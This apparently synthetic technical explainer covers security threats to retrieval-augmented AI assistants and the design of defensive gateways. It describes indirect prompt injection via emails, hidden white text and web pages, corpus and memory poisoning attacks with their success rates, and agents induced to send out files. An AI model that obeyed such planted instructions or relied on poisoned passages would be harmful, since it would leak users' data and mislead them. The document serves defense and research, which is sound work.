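# Securing retrieval-augmented generation: attack surface and gateway design

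## What retrieval adds to a language model, and what a gateway is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which does not include this morning's email or a company's internal wiki. Without the documents it needs, it will often give a fluent but wrong answer. Retrieval supplies the missing text, but it also adds text written by people whom neither the developer nor the user chose, which is the source of most of RAG's security problems.

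Employees at an imagined company ask an assistant about meetings, policies and suppliers. The assistant draws on email, an internal wiki and web pages. It answers 10,000 questions a day, using five passages of text for each, and has permission to send email on an employee's behalf. The figures are illustrative, but real products have the same parts.

### From source to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline formally. The pipeline begins with a corpus D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, the set of documents the system may fetch. For the assistant, D contains every email, wiki page and web page it can reach.

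Ingestion comes next. A program copies each document, extracts the text and cuts it into passages, which the system will index and retrieve as units (many papers call them "chunks"). Extraction discards much of what a human reader relies on. White text on a white background, tiny fonts and document metadata can all come through as ordinary words. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, lists all three as hiding places for instructions aimed at AI tools.

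An encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, the searchable form of the corpus. When an employee asks a question q, the encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever compares this embedding with the stored ones and returns the k most similar passages. In symbols, R(q, D) ↦ D_q, and for the assistant k = 5. Because the retriever ranks passages only by similarity, a forged expenses policy that uses much the same words as the real one will score about the same.

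Software now joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and the five passages into the model's input. Arzanipour and colleagues call the question with its passages the augmented query, q′ = (q, D_q). The model generates a response, y = G(q′), and the system delivers it. The response is usually an answer on the employee's screen, but it may instead be a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out, such as sending a message to a particular address.

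A plain language model has no store like the one in the middle of this pipeline. Outsiders may be able to add to the store or probe it with questions. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose answers reveal that a certain diagnosis is in the index, and so reveal something about a named patient, although the system never displays the record. The attack surfaces differ by who can write, read or steer at each stage. The assembly step, however, has a weakness that better control of the store does not remove.

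### One input for instructions and data

The system often assembles the model's input by concatenating text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p followed by the data d as one string. Whoever wrote d can include instructions in it.

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. With parameterized queries, the developer sets the structure of the query first, and the database then treats whatever the user typed as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix depends on SQL having a grammar, which a parser can use to tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar,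 and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or part of one), so prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

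*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can treat data as instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In one example, a simulated email client built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was told to summarize some emails and ignore any requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to reply with a confirmation. The model issued the call to send it.

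To measure this tendency, the researchers put a small unrelated question, the probe, in either the instructions or the data. For example, a model might have to judge the sentiment of a paragraph that ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe when it should only have processed it as data. Among the probes a model answers when they are in the instructions, the separation score is the share it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. Scores for nine models ranged from 13% to 73%. The best prompt wording the researchers found raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, though it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the average score of seven smaller models to about 95%, but the share of probes they answered in the instructions fell from 68% to 50%.

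These models are from early 2024 or before, so the scores are out of date. The test is still useful, and *ASIDE* (2025) uses it to evaluate an attempt to build the separation into the model's architecture.

Chat systems label each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool output, and training is supposed to give the roles different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify these roles from a model's internal states. They used identical web text under each label so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The classifiers still responded to style, and identified text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70%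 where it was highest.

There is also an argument that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any observer could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error is

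P\* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ: 0 if they are identically distributed, 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.98 the best observer still errs 1% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "please" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, the overlap is an assumption of the paper and not something it proves. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of perfection. It leaves room for a model that fails very rarely.

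A cautious reading is that labels help but should not be the only defense. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics.

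### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits this weakness by putting text into the model's input that makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and it enters the input when someone else asks a question.

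Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed the attack working against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. An attacker could plant text on a public page and wait for it to be retrieved, or send it by email. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The threats they listed included one involving a personal assistant that reads emails, has access to private data and can send mail, which is nearly the same as the company assistant.

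The change matters because it can let an outsider use an employee's permissions. An employee who types a hostile instruction into the assistant can mostly reach only what that employee could already reach. A stranger who emails the employee has no access to the company's systems, but if the assistant retrieves the email and follows instructions in it, it does so with the employee's access.

People now attempt prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who receive them. Smith describes two court cases. In Brazil, lawyers put an instruction to the court's AI system in a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings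 that told any AI reviewer to side with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings. Those attempts were crude, but a more sophisticated attack was possible through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak sensitive data without a click from the user. Researchers exposed the flaw, and Microsoft has since repaired it.

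### From one answer to an agent

In a system that retrieves once and then answers, the developer's code always runs one search and the model writes one reply for a person to read. An injected instruction can make the reply false or add a misleading link to it, but the person still decides whether to act on the reply.

An agent is a system in which a model chooses and calls tools, such as search or email, over several steps. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, describe the usual loop: plan, select a tool, execute, update the state, and repeat until the goal is met or the budget runs out. Because the result of each step feeds the next, a hostile passage retrieved in step one can influence what the agent searches for in step two and whom it writes to in step three. If the agent keeps a memory, the passage may also affect a later conversation.

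The company assistant is an agent because the model decides when to search and when to send mail. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's latest messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the contract file. In the retrieve-once design, the worst outcome is a bad summary, but an assistant with the mail tool may send the contract outside the company. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and must validate its output before anything executes it.

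### The gateway

That validation can happen in a gateway, a component that traffic between users, models, documents and tools must pass through, and which can allow, change, block or log that traffic. In the company assistant, one gateway could sit between the retriever and the model and drop a suspect passage. Another could sit between the model and the mail server and hold any message to an outside address until the employee confirms it. A check is not a gateway in this sense if the agent can bypass it, for instance because it also has the mail server's password.

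The case for putting the check outside the model follows from the earlier comparison with databases. Parameterized queries enforce the separation in the database engine, before hostile text can have any effect. A language model has no such place to enforce it, so the surrounding software must do so. Pant and colleagues exclude external policy engines from their theorem for this reason. David C recommends limiting what the system can do with deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code with fixed rules. He also repeats a principle from an exchange between two developers that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then lose the mail tool until it starts afresh. This is safe, but it is a serious loss of function for an assistant whose job is answering email.

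Some parts of a gateway resist manipulation by an attacker's text better than others. A rule about who may receive mail gives the same result no matter how persuasive the email behind the request is. Many gateways also use a trained classifier or a second language model to judge whether text looks hostile, but that model takes the attacker's text as input, so the text may be able to affect the result. The recipient rule, however, can't determine whether the employee wanted the message sent.

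### Two rates

Two rates measure how well such a check performs. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check wrongly flags.

Suppose testers send the company assistant 200 emails with planted instructions, and 6 of them cause it to send out a file. The attack success rate is 6/200, or 3%. On an ordinary day the assistant retrieves 50,000 passages (10,000 questions, five passages each). If all are harmless and the check flags 500, the false-positive rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, about 4.9% of questions (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 490 a day, lose at least one harmless passage.

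The attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker has. At 3% per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's safety documentation) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a system that operates a graphical interface, without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If the graphical interface attempts without safeguards had been independent, about eight would have been enough to pass 78%. They were evidently not independent, because some targets were compromised quickly and others resisted.

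Developers also measure attack success differently. In its account of prompt injection defenses for browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker (one who adjusts the attack to the defenses) 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That figure cannot be compared with the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

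Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is real progress, and the separation scores of 2024 no longer represent the state of the art. Still, if the 129 browser trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Anthropic also ran the browser test itself, in its own software. In actual use, a stranger who has the company assistant's address can keep sending it emails indefinitely.

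## Mapping who can write, read and steer at each stage

Before deciding where to put a gateway, whoever secures the company assistant has to list every source and who can write to it, every store and who can read it, and every action an answer can trigger. They need these lists to work out where a stranger's text can get in, who can get private text out, and what the assistant might do in between.

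### Three lists

The list should name everyone who can add text to each of the assistant's sources, including people the company never meant to let in. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can write to that employee's inbox. Employees with edit rights can write to the wiki, and so can anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. If someone copies a supplier's price list into a wiki page, the supplier also counts as a writer to the wiki. A web page's owner controls most of its text, but commenters may control the rest.

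*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) separates fetching a document from cleaning and indexing it, because only fetching takes in documents directly from outsiders. It treats fetching as one of two trust boundaries, the points where untrusted text enters the system. The other is where retrieved passages join the model's input. An indexed passage can't be reliably traced to its author unless the fetching program recorded who wrote it, so a gateway at the second boundary depends on records made during fetching.

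The list of stores includes the index and the embeddings, and may also include cached answers, an agent's memory and logs. Attackers can sometimes turn embeddings back into much of the source text, according to *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of ten risks from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The same entry recommends detailed, immutable logs of what the system retrieves. These logs help detect attacks, but they add another store of sensitive text with its own set of readers.

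Anyone who can question the assistant reads the index indirectly, even without opening a store. Arzanipour and colleagues sort such adversaries by whether they can see inside the system or only its answers, and by whether they already know some of the documents or training data. In their terms, a salesperson at the company who knows nothing about the personnel files is an unaware observer. A colleague who used to work in personnel is an aware observer and can ask much more pointed questions. A contractor who administers the index is either an aware or an unaware insider.

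Some of the assistant's actions are easy to overlook. It can show an answer, include a link that the employee may follow, send email, write to its memory, and run another search. If that search goes to the web, the assistant sends the query text outside the company.

To turn the lists into a map, the company can trace the text of each writer it does not trust through the stores to every action that text could influence. Any path from an untrusted writer to a harmful action with no fixed rule along the way is a candidate for a gateway.

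### Surfaces, objectives and targets

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a taxonomy, SLOT, for labeling such paths. SLOT describes an attack by its surface, objective and target, and pairs each surface with a layer where a defense can act. The survey applies it to 135 studies, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defenses and 15 evaluations.

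| Surface | What the attacker does | Attack studies | Defense studies acting at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning before retrieval | Adds or edits documents in the corpus | 42 | 4 |
| Manipulation of retrieval | Alters the question, the ranking or the retriever | 5 | 12 |
| Exploitation of retrieved context | Uses retrieved text to instruct the model | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private knowledge | Infers or recovers protected content | 16 | 19 |

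Attackers target the three standard properties of information security. An attack on integrity makes the assistant give or act on content that the attacker chose, such as a false bank account for a supplier. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected content.

An attacker's target is either fixed or open-ended. With a fixed target, the attacker knows the exact questions in advance, for instance "What is the hotel limit for Paris?" With an open-ended target, the attacker wants to shift the answers to any future question about a supplier, however employees word it. The same distinction applies to theft, where one attacker wants to know whether a particular person's file is in the index and another wants to recover as much of the index as possible without knowing what it contains. Checking one question at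 a time is a poor way to catch an open-ended attack, because the effect may show only across many questions.

### Reading the counts

Xu and colleagues point out three mismatches. The largest is in the stage targeted, since 42 attacks begin at the corpus but only four defenses act there. Two of the four trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps with cleanup but does not keep the document out of the corpus. The other two deal with provenance, the record of where a document came from.

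The survey files each study under the first point where its attack or defense acts, so the count of four can leave out defenses against poisoning. For example, a filter that removes planted passages after retrieval counts as a retrieval defense. The same rule helps explain why the third row has only one attack, since an attacker who plants a document full of instructions acts on the corpus first. The counts do show that researchers mostly try to deal with a bad document after it has entered the corpus.

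The second mismatch concerns targets. Of the 64 attacks, 31 are open-ended, compared with two of the 56 defenses and one of the 15 evaluations. Both of those defenses limit disclosure, one by building a synthetic corpus with a formal privacy guarantee and the other by tracking what a sequence of questions has revealed. The sample therefore contains no defense labeled for open-ended poisoning, the kind an attacker would use to change what the assistant tells everyone about a supplier. Some defenses might still work against it, because the label reflects the setting the researchers addressed, but a good result on a fixed list of questions is no evidence of whether they do.

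The third mismatch, a qualitative judgment, is that many defenses look for passages that seem odd or that other passages don't support, while recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus.

Xu and colleagues searched five scholarly databases for work first made public between May 2020 and April 2026 that had a RAG term and a security term in the title or abstract. The search returned 17,256 records, which merging reduced to 8,262. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, screened the abstracts and then the full texts, leaving 552 eligible works. Experts picked 132 of these, and following citations added three more.

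The experts kept a work if it added a distinct mechanism, setting, control or finding. The sample therefore reflects variety, and its ratios could differ from those among the 552. The only attack in the third row comes from the paper by Greshake and colleagues on indirect prompt injection, which the keyword search missed and the survey found through citations. So the search probably also missed plenty of work on ordinary document security, such as edit permissions, review before publication and signed documents, which protect a corpus whether or not anyone has written a RAG paper about them. The figure of four is better evidence that few researchers have tested such controls against RAG attacks than that few controls exist.

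These counts of papers also do not measure danger, because a new way to poison a corpus may be easier to publish than a sound procedure for reviewing wiki edits. Xu and colleagues describe their tables as a qualitative synthesis.

Other reviews agree in part. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 152 papers and found that data poisoning was the largest single topic, at 28.4%. Nouyep and colleagues place 16 of the 38 attacks in their catalog at document ingestion. These reviews draw on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviews differ on the balance between attack and defense. Nouyep and colleagues include 31 attack papers and 9 defense papers, whereas Xu and colleagues include 64 and 56. Search terms may explain some of this difference, because the six keyword queries that Nouyep and colleagues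 ran on preprints included "RAG attack" and "RAG poisoning", but none named a defense. A general shortage of defense research is therefore doubtful, though a shortage of defense research on the corpus has better support.

### From a catalog to a risk profile

A taxonomy names attacks without identifying which ones apply to the company's assistant. Nouyep and colleagues built their meta-model to identify them. It is a fixed structure for describing the security of any RAG system, which they filled with material from 43 publications. Each entry links a surface to an attack, the weakness it exploits, the resulting risk, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, attackers can use the document surface for corpus poisoning, which exploits a failure to verify that data is authentic and puts the corpus's integrity at risk. The catalog links eleven mitigations to that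 risk. In total, the catalog contains 8 surfaces, 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations.

Six facts about a deployment then narrow the catalog:

- whether the system handles plain text, knowledge graphs, or images and other media
- whether its documents come from internal, authenticated or open sources
- how exposed it is to the network
- whether it keeps a memory
- where the model runs
- whether it can take actions

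Suppose the company assistant handles only text, keeps a memory, and uses a model in the cloud. The published rules remove five of the 41 risks (one specific to graphs and four specific to media other than text), which leaves 36. Email and the web are open sources, so four poisoning risks stay at their normal level instead of falling as they would with internal sources. The cloud model makes three confidentiality risks worse.

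The result for actions is less useful. Because the assistant can send email, the rules add an "orchestration" surface to its profile, but the catalog contains no attack dedicated to that surface. The catalog also treats attacks one at a time, so it cannot represent a planted instruction that leads to a stolen file, the attack path that should concern the company most. One person did the coding, and nobody has yet validated the model on a production system. A listed mitigation may rest on logical deduction alone. The catalog is useful for finding rows missing from the map, but it gives little help in ranking them by importance.

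### The OWASP entry

OWASP added vector and embedding weaknesses to the 2025 edition of its list of LLM risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The entry covers unauthorized access, leaks and conflicts between sources that share a database, recovery of text from embeddings, poisoning, and unintended changes in the model's behavior. Its example of the last is an assistant that becomes less sympathetic to a worried student after retrieval, which may be a real defect but doesn't involve the failure of a security boundary.

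The entry recommends validating sources, classifying combined data, logging, and using stores that enforce permissions. Most of this suits the company assistant, but the advice to accept data only from trusted and verified sources does not, because an email assistant that followed it would ignore new customers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition appeared on August 4. Security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* puts the vector entry ninth, down from eighth, with its scope unchanged. For this edition, OWASP compared its community vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The low rank is only slightly reassuring, because these databases record flaws in products, and a company that finds a forged page in its own wiki has little reason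 to report it to them.

Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs, is third on the list and more relevant to the assistant. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury, technology chief of the security company Zenity, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point is consistent with the gap in the academic catalog.

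### Is this a surface of its own?

A skeptical engineer could object that none of this needs a separate name. A hidden instruction in an email is prompt injection, and it can work just as well when an employee pastes the email into an ordinary chatbot. An assistant that shows a salesperson the payroll file has an access control bug, a type of bug much older than language models. On this view, fixing those two problems would leave nothing specific to retrieval.

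Xu and colleagues count a risk as part of RAG security only if external knowledge carries the threat, creates an entry point that prompt-only use lacks, or materially amplifies the threat's persistence, transferability or reach. They exclude, for example, jailbreaks that a user types in and leaks of memorized training data. This is a sensible rule for choosing papers, but it does not defeat the objection, because a risk needs to meet only one of the three conditions and the first is easy to meet. Every hostile email that a model reads is external content carrying a threat, which is what the skeptic calls prompt injection.

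Some attacks would still work even if the model never followed an instruction in retrieved text and the retriever never returned a passage that the employee may not read. A forged expenses policy can mislead employees with just a wrong number, and every employee has permission to read it. PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages, succeeded 97% of the time on one question set with five planted passages per question. An attacker who tampers with the ranking can also make an outdated page displace the current one without breaking any permission.

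False documents also fool people who read them directly, but someone who opens the wiki can see the page's author, its date and perhaps the competing version, while someone who asks the assistant may see one confidently worded sentence. A forged wiki page can also affect many conversations, whereas an email pasted into a chatbot affects one. If the page ranks in the top five for one question in 500, it reaches 20 of the assistant's 10,000 daily questions until someone removes it.

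The objection is stronger on confidentiality. If the retriever returns only what the employee may open, clever questions reveal nothing that the employee couldn't have read directly. The problem remains where a record may inform an answer but must not appear in it, which is roughly how Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge. A medical assistant that uses other patients' records to advise on a treatment has this problem. The company assistant can avoid it by applying each employee's permissions before retrieval.

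Nouyep and colleagues matched attacks to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses. Of their 16 poisoning attacks, 14 fell under one item, the failure to verify that data is authentic. A skeptic will see this as an old problem, while Nouyep and colleagues think the list is too coarse. Both views have merit, but the usual remedy for that weakness is to verify where the data came from, and a wiki page with a genuine signature can still contain false information.

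Retrieval can also change a model's behavior without an attack. Nouyep and colleagues cite an experiment by An, Zhang and Dredze in which retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the retrieved documents were safe.

RAG's attack surface is distinct, though less so than the number of papers suggests. Most of the remedies are familiar: permissions, provenance, review and logs. A company that controls who can edit its wiki has begun to secure its RAG system, but it still has to check what happens when the assistant retrieves a page written by an authorized editor.

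### The company assistant, mapped

The map below assumes that only employees can question the assistant, that it keeps a memory for each employee, and that an outside provider runs the model. The last column uses the four attack surfaces defined by Xu and colleagues. They note that any attack may escalate into an unsafe action but don't define a separate surface for actions, so the last two rows have no label of their own. The first path to trace is the one from the inbox through the model's input to outgoing email, because it lets a stranger's words influence what leaves the company.

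| Part | Who can write to it | Who can read it | What hostile text there can steer | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone with the employee's address | The employee, and the assistant on the employee's behalf | That employee's answers, searches and outgoing email | Poisoning, exploitation |
| Wiki | Employees with edit rights, thieves with their passwords, outsiders whose text employees copy in | Employees, according to each page's permissions | Answers to everyone who asks about the topic | Poisoning, exploitation |
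| Web pages | Site owners and commenters | Everyone | Any answer or action that draws on the page | Poisoning, exploitation |
| Index and embeddings | The ingestion program and administrators | Administrators directly, employees through answers | What any question can retrieve | Poisoning, extraction |
| Retriever | Its developer, the encoder's supplier, and employees through the wording of questions | Administrators | Which five passages the model reads | Manipulation |
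| Model input | The developer, the employee, and the authors of the five passages | The model's provider | The answer and the next tool call | Exploitation |
| Memory | The model, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Administrators, and the assistant in that employee's later conversations | Later answers and actions | Poisoning, extraction |
| Logs | The system, which copies in questions and passages | Administrators and auditors | Nothing, unless someone adds the logs to the corpus | Extraction |
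| Answer on screen | The model | The employee | What the employee believes, clicks or forwards | None |
| Outgoing email | The model, which chooses the recipient and the text | Whoever receives it | What leaves the company, and what recipients do in its name | None |

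## Keeping planted documents from deciding answers

Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that the system retrieves them and answers as the attacker wants. The documents don't need to contain instructions. A forged wiki page with the wrong hotel limit for Paris would be a mild case, but one with a false bank account for a supplier could be very expensive.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

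Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what makes a planted passage work. Let q be the question, D the corpus, Γ the set of planted passages and t the answer the attacker wants. With R for the retriever and G for the model, a planted passage p should meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** p ∈ R(q, D ∪ Γ). The passage ranks among the k most similar to the question.
- **Generation:** G(q, {p}) = t. The model gives the attacker's answer when p is the only passage it reads.

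The generation condition is a simplification, because the model normally reads p alongside other passages. The reasoning is that a passage that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it when the model also reads others.

Planted passages affect answers through both how well they rank and what they say. On one set of questions, passages that only repeated the question filled every place in the results but changed just 3% of answers. Passages that stated the false answer, with nothing added to help them rank, filled about half the places and changed 69% of answers. On a second set of questions, these plain false statements succeeded every time. An attacker without technical skill may therefore be able to change answers by writing a clear, false page on the right topic.

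### What the 2024 tests measured

Zou and colleagues used three public collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages), and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web passages). They chose 100 factual questions from each and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to every question. The attacker could not read the corpus or query the answering model. The attacker also had no access to the retriever in the black-box setting, but knew its parameters in the white-box setting.

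With five planted passages per question, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of targets in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. The white-box attack succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90%, so keeping the retriever secret would have barely helped the defender.

The 97% attack success rate comes from a test in which the retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so planted text filled about 96% of the places and the model rarely saw a genuine passage. The result shows how easily planted text can outrank genuine passages, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model weighs conflicting information. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages, of which at most five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% to 43% of the HotpotQA questions.

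In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a case that was harder for the attacker, with only one planted passage among ten. Two small open models gave the false answer 37% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. GPT-3.5 gave it 14% to 32% of the time.

PoisonedRAG also worked in more complete applications. In the black-box setting, a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages gave the attacker's answer 94% to 100% of the time. An agent that generated its own search queries gave it 52% to 72% of the time, perhaps because those queries differed from the question the attacker had prepared for.

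Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the black-box passages were retrieved for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. A company that tracked only its assistant's average accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

### Newer models and true statements

These results are dated, since they come from PaLM 2, GPT-4 and other models of that generation. Newer attacks need fewer planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets.

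*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests current models with an attack that uses no false statements. The agent must answer questions in steps, using what it finds in one document to search for the next. The attack changes only a document's presentation: the order of its sentences, the emphasis, the tone, and which other true facts appear nearby. In the paper's example, an agent must find the drug that reverses a particular blood thinner. The edited document emphasizes a different blood thinner, so the agent follows that one and names the wrong antidote, although every statement it cites is true of something.

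The researchers tested three agent designs with models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen). The attack edited at most 30% of a document's text and succeeded on 83.3% of 144 test questions. That figure assumes the agent retrieves the edited document, but the attack also worked in a separate test with a real retriever, where 97.1% of the edited documents stayed in the top three results and the success rate came within 8.3 points of the main result.

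In this test, the attacker could query the agent while refining the edits. An outsider can't do that to the company's assistant if only employees can question it. The test also didn't measure how often current models believe an outright forgery. Still, it is good evidence that more capable models have not made retrieved text safe to rely on.

### Future questions, refusals and memory

For open-ended targets, Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that optimize planted text against a sample of likely questions. GASLITE makes the text rank highly for unseen questions about a concept, UniC-RAG groups varied questions so that a few passages can cover them all, and MIRAGE simulates the questions that different kinds of users would ask.

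An attacker can also plant a document that makes the model decline to answer, as in the Blocker attack by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov. Employees may assume that the wiki just doesn't cover the question, so the refusal could last longer than a false answer that someone can check. A sudden rise in refusals on one topic is worth investigating.

Attackers can poison an agent's memory as well as the documents it searches. Xu and colleagues list three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that affect what an agent later retrieves, plans or does. Suppose the company assistant summarizes a stranger's email and saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. The note remains even if the email is deleted, and when the employee asks about the supplier a month later, the assistant retrieves what looks like its own earlier conclusion. Each note should therefore identify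 the email's sender, and the assistant should trust the note no more than the email. The company can also require the employee's approval before the assistant saves anything drawn from an outside source.

### Why filters for odd text miss good poison

One defense is to flag passages that look abnormal, often by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Random characters have high perplexity, but GPT-4 wrote most of the planted text in PoisonedRAG, and it reads like ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also flagged a large share of genuine ones.

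The other simple defenses tested did little better. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each planted passage was worded differently. Rephrasing the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. Two advanced RAG designs, which assess the retrieved text or the model's own answer, still gave the attacker's answer 70% to 87% of the time.

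The two conditions explain these failures. A successful planted passage is relevant to the question and leads clearly to an answer, just like a good genuine passage. Improving it on either count makes it look more like what the retriever is supposed to find. Mu and colleagues make a related point when they attribute poisoning to the retriever's dependence on similarity of meaning and the model's excessive reliance on its context.

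The edits in the 2026 test are even harder to detect because they add no false claims for a fact checker to find and no instructions for an injection detector to flag. The strongest existing defense that Zhou and colleagues tested left the attack success rate at 75.7%. Their own defense, which standardizes how each document is presented before the model reads it, cut the rate to 15.3%, or 23.6% against an adaptive attacker. It works because it removes the attacker's means of influence without having to identify hostile documents, though so far only its inventors have tested it.

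### Limiting who can write, and checking what they add

If the text of a planted document often gives no sign of an attack, the company needs to control how documents get into the corpus. Few researchers have tested defenses at the point of entry, but the basic measures are ordinary document management.

The first defense is to restrict who can write. Suppose 2,000 employees can edit the wiki but only 40 can edit its finance policies. A thief who steals five employees' passwords at random has about a 10% chance of getting at least one that gives edit access to the policies (1 − 0.98⁵). But the restriction protects answers only if the assistant searches just the restricted pages for questions about expenses. If it searches the whole wiki for the Paris hotel limit, it could retrieve a forged page from elsewhere in the wiki as easily as the real policy.

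Email needs a different rule, since the company can't choose who writes to it. The assistant can keep each message in an index that serves only its recipient, so a stranger's email affects only that employee. Public websites are harder still to control. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The assistant can still use web pages for questions about the outside world, but it has no reason to use them for questions about the company's own policies.

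The second measure is to check each document before it enters the index. For a finance policy, a second editor could approve every change, with the old version staying in the index until then. Given the 2026 results, the reviewer should see changes in order and emphasis as well as wording. Software can flag a new page that contradicts an approved one, such as a second page with a different hotel limit. Reviewing 100 policy changes a week at five minutes each would take just over eight hours. That is practical for policies but impractical for email, so unreviewed sources need some other limit on their influence.

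### Recording where text came from, and weighting it

The third measure is to record provenance. The ingestion program can store each passage's source, author account, edit time, version and any approver, but it must do so when it fetches the document. Copying is the most common way to lose track of the original source. When an employee pastes a supplier's price list into the wiki, the wiki records the employee as the author, so the page needs a separate field for the original source.

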